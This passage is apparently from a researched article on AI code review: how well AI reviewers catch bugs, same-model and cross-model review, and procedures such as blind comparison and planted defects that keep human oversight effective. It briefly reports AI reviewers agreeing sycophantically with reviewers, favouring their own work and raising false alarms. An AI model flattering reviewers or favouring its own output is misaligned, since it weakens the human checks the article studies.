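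If the person wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, independently of the AI, the two together raise about 130 false alarms. The person's check catches 12 more defects and raises about 40 more false alarms. It is worthwhile if a missed defect does much more harm than three or four needless discussions, as it would in the payment service.

The person can also dismiss the AI's wrong warnings, which is useful even if they find no problems the AI missed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often say that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A reviewer who accepts every warning passes those false warnings on to the code's author.

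### How good are AI reviewers now?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Every change has a bug that developers confirmed and fixed. In the open-source set, human reviewers caught half the bugs before the merge, and developers discovered the other half later.

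AI agents reviewed each change with access to the whole project and the author's description, but were not told that it contained a bug. Three language models then judged whether any of an agent's five top-ranked findings matched the known bug.

The best agent used Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the public bugs. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Opus 4.6, an older model, found 47.7%. The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so people and the agent tended to find the same ones. Between them, they found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with about 86% if their successes had been independent. In the formula above, s is about 36%, the share of the agent's misses that people had caught.

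These figures don't show how good human reviewers are. The set contains equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and missed, so people score 50% by design. It also excludes bugs that nobody has discovered yet, which both people and agents may be bad at finding.

The benchmark also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Every change contained a bug, so the agents never reviewed sound code, and the researchers did not check whether findings that didn't match the known bug were correct. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and about one in eight of those findings pointed to the known bug. The others may have been real bugs, trivial points or mistakes.

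Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the private code. Reviewers could have spotted 46.1% of the public bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of the private ones. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files or running a test. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and rarely ran the code.

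Authors' explanations of their code sometimes misled the models. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had stated, in both a code comment and the pull request description, what the code was meant to do.

An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to any one change. The odds that an agent caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines alone revealed it, and lower for large changes and for bug fixes. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. A calibrated reviewer would rely on the AI for a small, self-contained change and check more carefully when correctness depends on something outside the change, such as what a card processor does with a new key.

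The researchers conclude that teams can skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. For anything consequential, they recommend that an accountable person make the final decision.

### When one model writes and reviews the change

A second check adds least when the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author, which is a particular risk when one model both writes and reviews the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that also had an AI review. In about 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, although one product can run different models. At OpenAI, more than 92% of technical staff use the coding agent Codex, which also reviews every internal pull request.

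*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Given how many errors each model found alone, the mixed pair would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent, so these two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict, despite coming from different companies.

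GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4 too. Song's software compared the reviews with error descriptions in Korean, but two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English. On the ten programs, however, a single review by Claude scored higher than one by GPT-5.4, because Claude raised fewer points that matched no planted error.

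Stronger models might not be more independent of each other. Song cites Kim and colleagues' (2025) analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made errors that were more alike.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the reviewer's decision is final. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles. A reviewing model then read each draft without running it and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

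| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its programs by reviewing them, so a model can correct some of its own mistakes. Claude broke as many programs as it fixed when it reviewed its own work. Codex's reviews made Claude's programs worse, although a second opinion from a different model might have seemed the most valuable kind.

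Nobody in this experiment could reject a bad correction, so it shows the harm false alarms do when someone acts on all of them. A strong engineer who follows every comment from a weaker AI reviewer risks the same harm. Adding a different model as a second reviewer is worthwhile only if it is accurate enough, or if someone checks its comments before changing the code.

### AI review in one company and 207 open-source projects

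*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) is an early field study of AI review with a much older model, GPT-4. It covers 4,335 pull requests from three projects at Beko, a home appliance maker whose software division had adopted a review tool based on that model. Of these, 1,568 dated from after the tool's introduction.

Developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. Most of the developers surveyed saw a minor improvement in code quality, but some complained of faulty or irrelevant comments. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

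The trend in closing time varied between projects, and other things may have changed at Beko in the same period. Developers marked 73.8% of the comments as resolved, which shows that they found most comments worth acting on, or easier to accept than to dispute. Some of those comments may still have been wrong, because a developer who follows bad advice also marks the comment as resolved.

In a much larger study of more recent tools, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared the period before each project used AI reviewers with two later periods, first when it used language models that only commented and then when it used agents that could also explore the project and run tools.

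In the agent period, reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects. In projects that took up AI review gradually, review time fell by 2.5 days per thousand changed lines, from 8.5. In those that switched quickly to agents, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. It did not change significantly in projects that had already used language models for most reviews.

Part of the apparent gain could come from larger changes. A 200-line change that takes two days counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 400-line change that also takes two days counts as five. Zhong and colleagues found that, in the two groups that sped up, people tended to use agents on larger changes.

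The study found no matching improvement in quality. It measured quality by "review smells", which are warning signs in the process such as a missing description or a very large change, and did not count the bugs that got through. In the periods with AI review, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those involving AI.

Most of that difference came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and in more than half of those with AI. Any tool that reviews every change will trigger it, even if its reviews are excellent. The study therefore gives no good evidence that AI review made the code better or worse.

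Its description of individual reviews is more worrying. When an agent commented first or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added a single short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The person may have had good reason to trust the agent, but the comment gives little sign of a second check.

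### Should teams drop human review?

Some teams have concluded that people no longer need to read most changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviews changes to a coding product whose code is about 90% AI-written. Software runs tests, AI agents look for bugs and security problems, and a classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. The team releases changes gradually and can quickly undo them.

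Wang argues that teams should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it, not just whether a person has read it. Between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but undone changes are as coarse a measure here as in He and colleagues' study. Anthropic also sells AI review. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company launched another set of agents for reviewing pull requests.

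*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product written entirely by Codex, where agents do almost all the review and human review is optional. Lopopolo argues that agents work so fast that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He calls this approach irresponsible for teams that produce changes slowly, and doesn't know how coherent the design will stay over years. The product had hundreds of internal users, so the team could correct most mistakes before they reached the public. Mistakes that customers have already seen, such as a shop charging someone twice, are harder to correct.

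Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues for relying on the AI's verdict from the perspective of an individual developer. Martin admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading code, but works as if stopping were necessary, to find out which tests, guardrails and monitoring could replace reading.

Human review may also catch less than its defenders assume. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) used AI agents to turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 merged pull requests. The agents reported about 700 problems, 71% of which neither people nor bots had raised during review. But developers later fixed the same lines in 20 of the 345 missed cases that Cate could trace, when about 17 would be expected for other new code.

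Those misses apparently caused few immediate bugs, though the follow-up lasted six weeks at most. People had raised 43% of the problems that required judgement, but only 5% of those that a routine automated check could find. The 43% is probably too high, because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments. Even so, it makes little sense to have people look for problems that a simple program can find every time.

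One reason to keep human review is that it does more than find defects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory from them. Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality. But many argued that reading changes carefully is how a team comes to understand its code, share knowledge and take responsibility for it. If reviewers read less, they understand the code less well, and their later reviews get worse.

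These are opinions, not measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. That was probably true of many large systems before AI. It matters more if nobody understands the part that has just failed, or if the agents can't fix it.

People also know things about a change's purpose that no one has written down. For example, an AI reviewer can check whether a payment service retries three times as described, but a person may know that customers complained about duplicate charges last year and ask whether it should retry at all. A team can hold whoever merges a change accountable for it without requiring a second reader, as the Claude Code team does, but someone who hasn't read the code may struggle to explain or repair it.

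Agarwal and colleagues found that, in public projects, the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. They warn that such comparisons depend on whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer.

Osmani (2026) suggests in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. The earlier arithmetic helps with the question of damage. If a person spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 changes, the review takes 500 hours and finds 12 defects that the AI missed, or one every 42 hours. If the person finds only 36% of the AI's misses, as in the benchmark, the review finds about seven, or one every 70 hours.

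For a prototype that a few colleagues will use for a week, that is hard to justify. For code that takes customers' money, one serious bug could easily cost more than 70 hours of work, even without counting what the team learns from reading the code. But if the reviewer only skims the AI's comments and approves, the review takes less time and finds almost none of those defects. A team that accepts this has in effect dropped human review and shouldn't count the approval as a second check.

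## Which changes to the review process help?

The most promising change is to have the reviewer and the AI judge the code separately, then compare their findings. Experiments outside software support part of this procedure, but nobody appears to have tested all of it on code reviewers. Trials of other measures have mostly recorded what reviewers liked or how long they took, not which defects they missed.

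To avoid both automation bias and sycophancy, reviewers need to form an opinion before reading the AI's review, and the AI needs to review the work without being given that opinion. Reviewers who read the AI's review first may search less widely, as Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests. If they form an opinion first but then ask the AI to confirm it, the AI is more likely to agree with them.

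### A blind comparison

The procedure has three steps:

1. With any AI comments hidden, the reviewer reads the change and records a verdict, the reasons for it and the cases they traced through the code.
2. An AI reviews the same code in a new session. It gets the requirements and access to the project, but not the reviewer's verdict or the author's assurances.
3. The reviewer compares the two sets of findings and settles each difference by reading the code or running a test.

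The AI can work while the reviewer reads, so the second step need not cause a delay. The team should ask the AI for defects and the evidence for each, without suggesting an answer. The prompt should include the requirements the AI needs, such as "Customers must pay once per order", but leave out assurances, such as the word "safe" in "Adds safe retries".

Suppose a reviewer reads the payment change and records: "Approve. At most three attempts, each with a key. Traced: immediate success, processor down twice." The AI, which hasn't seen this note, reports that the loop creates a new key on every pass, so a lost reply could lead to a second charge. The note shows that the reviewer never traced a lost reply. They write a test for it:

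```
stand-in processor: charge the card, but lose the first reply
run one payment
count the charges on the card
```

The test counts two charges when the key is inside the loop and one when the key is above it. The reviewer rejects the change because of that result rather than because of how sure the AI sounded.

The same test also protects correct code. If the author had put the key above the loop and the AI had reported reusing one key as a fault, the test would count one charge and the reviewer could dismiss the comment. But if neither the reviewer nor the AI thinks of a lost reply, they will agree and the bug will get through. Their agreement is better evidence that the code is correct if they tend to miss different things.

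Design reviewers often have no test to run, but they can write down their own options, risks and assumptions before they see the AI's. If the AI assumes that a timed-out charge never went through and a reviewer doesn't, the reviewer can check the card processor's documentation. When reviewers have no way to check, they can give both positions to a new AI session without saying which is theirs.

The table shows what this procedure and the alternatives mainly address, and how far researchers have tested them in code review.

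| Measure | What it addresses | Tested in code review? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Automation bias and sycophancy, but adds to workload | No |
| Recording an answer before seeing the AI's | Automation bias, but adds to workload | No, only in other tasks |
| AI help on demand, not upfront | Automation bias, but leaves room for sycophancy | Yes, for preference |
| A fault-finding model that drafts the review | Workload, but may add to automation bias | Yes, for quality of critiques |
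| Hiding AI-written fixes from reviewers | Workload | Yes, for time |
| Rotating reviewers | Automation bias due to habituation | No |
| Auditing long runs of approvals | Automation bias, but adds to workload | No |
| Planting known defects | Automation bias, by measuring it | Only in experiments, not as a routine |
| A different model as reviewer | The harm from automation bias, not the bias itself | Only without human reviewers |

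### Committing to an answer first

The best evidence for the first step comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). They studied "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think when they might otherwise just accept a suggestion. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one.

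A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing a different one. This resembles an AI review that comments on variable names and logging but misses the payment key. The participants could have spotted the unrecognised ingredient in the picture, as a reviewer could spot the key in the code.

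Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others worked with one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion (they could then change their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table combines these three designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
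| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

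Forcing must also have made people do worse where the AI was right, by about five percentage points, because they did 19 points better on the quarter of questions where it was wrong but hardly any better overall. Committing to an answer may have made some of them too slow to give it up. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. A reviewer who has written "approve" may resist a correct warning about the key, which is one reason to settle disagreements with a test.

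Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, but not more mentally demanding. They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though those differences were not statistically significant. The outcome measures did not include time. Code reviewers could need considerably more of it, since they would have to complete their own review and then read the AI's.

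The measure may work only if the team has time for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers could learn to get past a forcing function by entering meaningless text. A reviewer with forty changes waiting can satisfy a mandatory verdict box by typing "looks fine". If the team keeps an impossible deadline, the extra step could also leave less time to think about the riskiest changes.

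### Reviewers preferred to see the AI's review first

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) is the closest field test of whether it matters when professional reviewers get AI help. In the experiment at WirelessCar, ten practitioners each reviewed the same two pull requests, one with an upfront AI review and the other with AI help only on demand. The researchers varied which pull request came with which kind of help. Four of the ten practitioners belonged to the team that owned the code.

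The researchers included the on-demand version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that an AI's comments can draw attention away from the rest of the code. Most participants still preferred the upfront version, especially for large changes, but some preferred to ask for help when they wanted to keep control of the review.

The experiment did not count the defects reviewers found, and their preferences may even conflict with what helps them find defects. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. When a tool spares reviewers the work of searching, that is part of why it is pleasant to use.

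One engineer at WirelessCar worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing something else. The engineer proposed a different order, in which the AI summarises the change, the reviewer looks for issues, and the reviewer then asks, "Are there any further issues?"

This comes close to a blind comparison. The final question is open, so the assistant has little to agree with unless the reviewer has already discussed their findings in the same chat. The opening summary is riskier. If it says the payment change adds safe retries, the reviewer starts with the AI's opinion that the retries are safe. A summary that lists only the changed files and the requirement they serve would bias the reviewer less.

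### A model that drafts the criticism

In the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years of Python experience then reviewed such code, either alone or with CriticGPT's comments already filled in when they started. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code.

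CriticGPT's draft made the contractors' critiques more comprehensive, though they often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They reported fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone, so they kept some of its false alarms. The code samples were short, and the contractors lacked the knowledge a maintainer has of a project.

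Another part of the study came closer to putting the human verdict first. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to recheck the answer using its critique. In 24% of those cases, people agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

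An AI check after a human verdict can therefore find problems the first person missed. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. Also, the people who looked again had read the critique first, so some may have accepted a fault that CriticGPT invented.

CriticGPT is far behind current AI reviewers, so its error rates matter less now than how people used its comments. The CriticGPT study did not test whether it is better to show people a pre-filled draft from the start or only after they have written their own critique.

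### Two randomised trials at Meta

Showing reviewers less can save them time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a human reviewer's comment and suggests a fix to the code's author. The researchers ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to check that the tool did not slow reviews.

In the first trial, both authors and reviewers could see the AI's suggested fixes, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. Maddila and colleagues found that reviewers were checking the fixes. In the second trial, the tool collapsed the fixes for reviewers but left them visible to authors. Viewing time then rose by 1.2%, too little to distinguish from no change.

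The trials measured time, not defects, so they can't show whether the extra checking was wasted, but they show that a small interface change affects how reviewers spend their time. A review tool could use a similar collapsed panel to hide the AI's review until the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

A developer at WirelessCar also thought that the AI might be more useful to authors before they submit a change. Authors could then fix simple faults early, which could reduce reviewers' workload. This would not prevent automation bias if reviewers looked less carefully because they knew an AI had already checked the code.

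### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues propose three measures against habituation, all untested in code review. Teams would limit the share of the agents' changes that any one person reviews, flag long runs of approvals for a second inspection, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

Rotation depends on some reviewers having had less exposure to AI-written changes. Where nearly all changes are AI-written, as at the company He and colleagues studied, few such reviewers would be left. Rotation also sends changes to people who know the code less well. Reviewers at WirelessCar already complained of missing context, and one estimated that they lost 20 minutes to even a three-minute interruption.

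A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 95% of an agent's changes are sound. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would still approve 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95^20). If a careless reviewer approved 20 changes unread, a perfect audit of those changes would also find nothing wrong 36% of the time.

Audits would be more informative if the team drew a random sample of approved changes from all reviewers and had someone inspect them without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's comments. The team could then estimate how many defects get through review, but the inspections would take time from reviewers who are already short of it.

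### Planting known defects

A team could measure attention more directly by putting a known defect into a change and recording whether the reviewer finds it. Researchers do this in experiments, but no team appears to have published a trial of it as a routine check on human reviewers.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) applies the idea to AI reviewers. The pipeline's checks were tested on 65 changes with planted defects and 69 without. They stopped 64 of the defective changes, and most of the defects would have got through without the AI agent that reviewed the code. That agent rejected 46 of the defective changes, 44 of them for the planted defect.

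Two features of that test would be useful for testing human reviewers. The researchers checked the reason for each rejection, because a reviewer can reject a faulty change over its formatting and still miss the fault. They also included sound changes, which reveal false alarms. The models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most sound changes, although many of their objections pointed to real weaknesses.

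OpenAI's work on CriticGPT suggests a way to make planted defects hard enough. Contractors added subtle bugs to code and checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. A team most needs its human reviewers for the defects that the AI misses. But OpenAI's researchers warn that planted bugs differ from the errors models naturally make, so reviewers' detection rate on planted bugs may not match their rate on real changes.

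For the payment service, a colleague could plant a defect by moving the key in the correct code back inside the loop, then send the change for review. Software would have to block the merge even if the reviewer approved it. To measure automation bias, the team would give some reviewers an AI review that doesn't mention the key and others no AI review. If those with the AI review found the defect less often, the AI review would have drawn their attention away from it.

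Such a test needs many reviews. If one person finds six of ten planted defects, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. The results would therefore be more informative about a whole team's process than about any individual. Reviewers who feel tested may also look for planted defects or resent the extra work.

### Using a different model to review

A different model may notice defects that the model that wrote the code would miss again. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. GitHub now offers Rubber Duck, which has a model from another company critique the coding agent's plans and code. At first, GPT models reviewed Claude's work. In May, GitHub added the option of having Claude review the work of GPT models (GitHub, 2026).

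GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of difficult coding tasks. GitHub did not compare this pair with Sonnet and a second Claude model, so the gain may come from getting any second opinion, or from GPT-5.4 being a strong reviewer, rather than from the difference between the companies' models.

Song's results suggest caution about using another company's model as the reviewer, particularly for code. Claude reviewed its own programs better than GPT-5.4 did because it raised fewer false alarms. Some false alarms from other companies' models flagged real features or tools as nonexistent. Asking for another review in the same conversation did not help either. Claude's second pass found 23% of all planted errors, compared with 28% for its first.

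One argument for switching models is that a model may favour its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's program in about 64% of the same comparisons, and much of Claude's preference was for documented code. When the researchers removed these style differences, no significant self-preference remained.

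Having a model review its own work is more worrying when it can't solve the problem itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on tasks they did badly, though longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this. If a model creates the payment key in the wrong place because it is wrong about what the key does, it will probably miss the mistake when it reviews that line.

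None of these studies tested whether a different reviewing model helps a person make a better decision. Using a different model doesn't prevent sycophancy either, because the second model can also agree with a reviewer who reveals their opinion.

### What large companies require

Some large companies have changed who must approve AI-written code, but accounts of these changes sometimes conflict. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

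Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents it discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. A company that did adopt the rule would add to its senior engineers' workload, and there is little evidence that seniority protects code reviewers from automation bias.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) describes how Cloudflare uses AI to enforce its internal engineering rules throughout development. This can relieve reviewers of routine checks. Meta and Anthropic's Claude Code team similarly reduce reviewers' routine work by reserving human review for riskier changes.

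In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. No large company appears to have published a rule requiring reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's.
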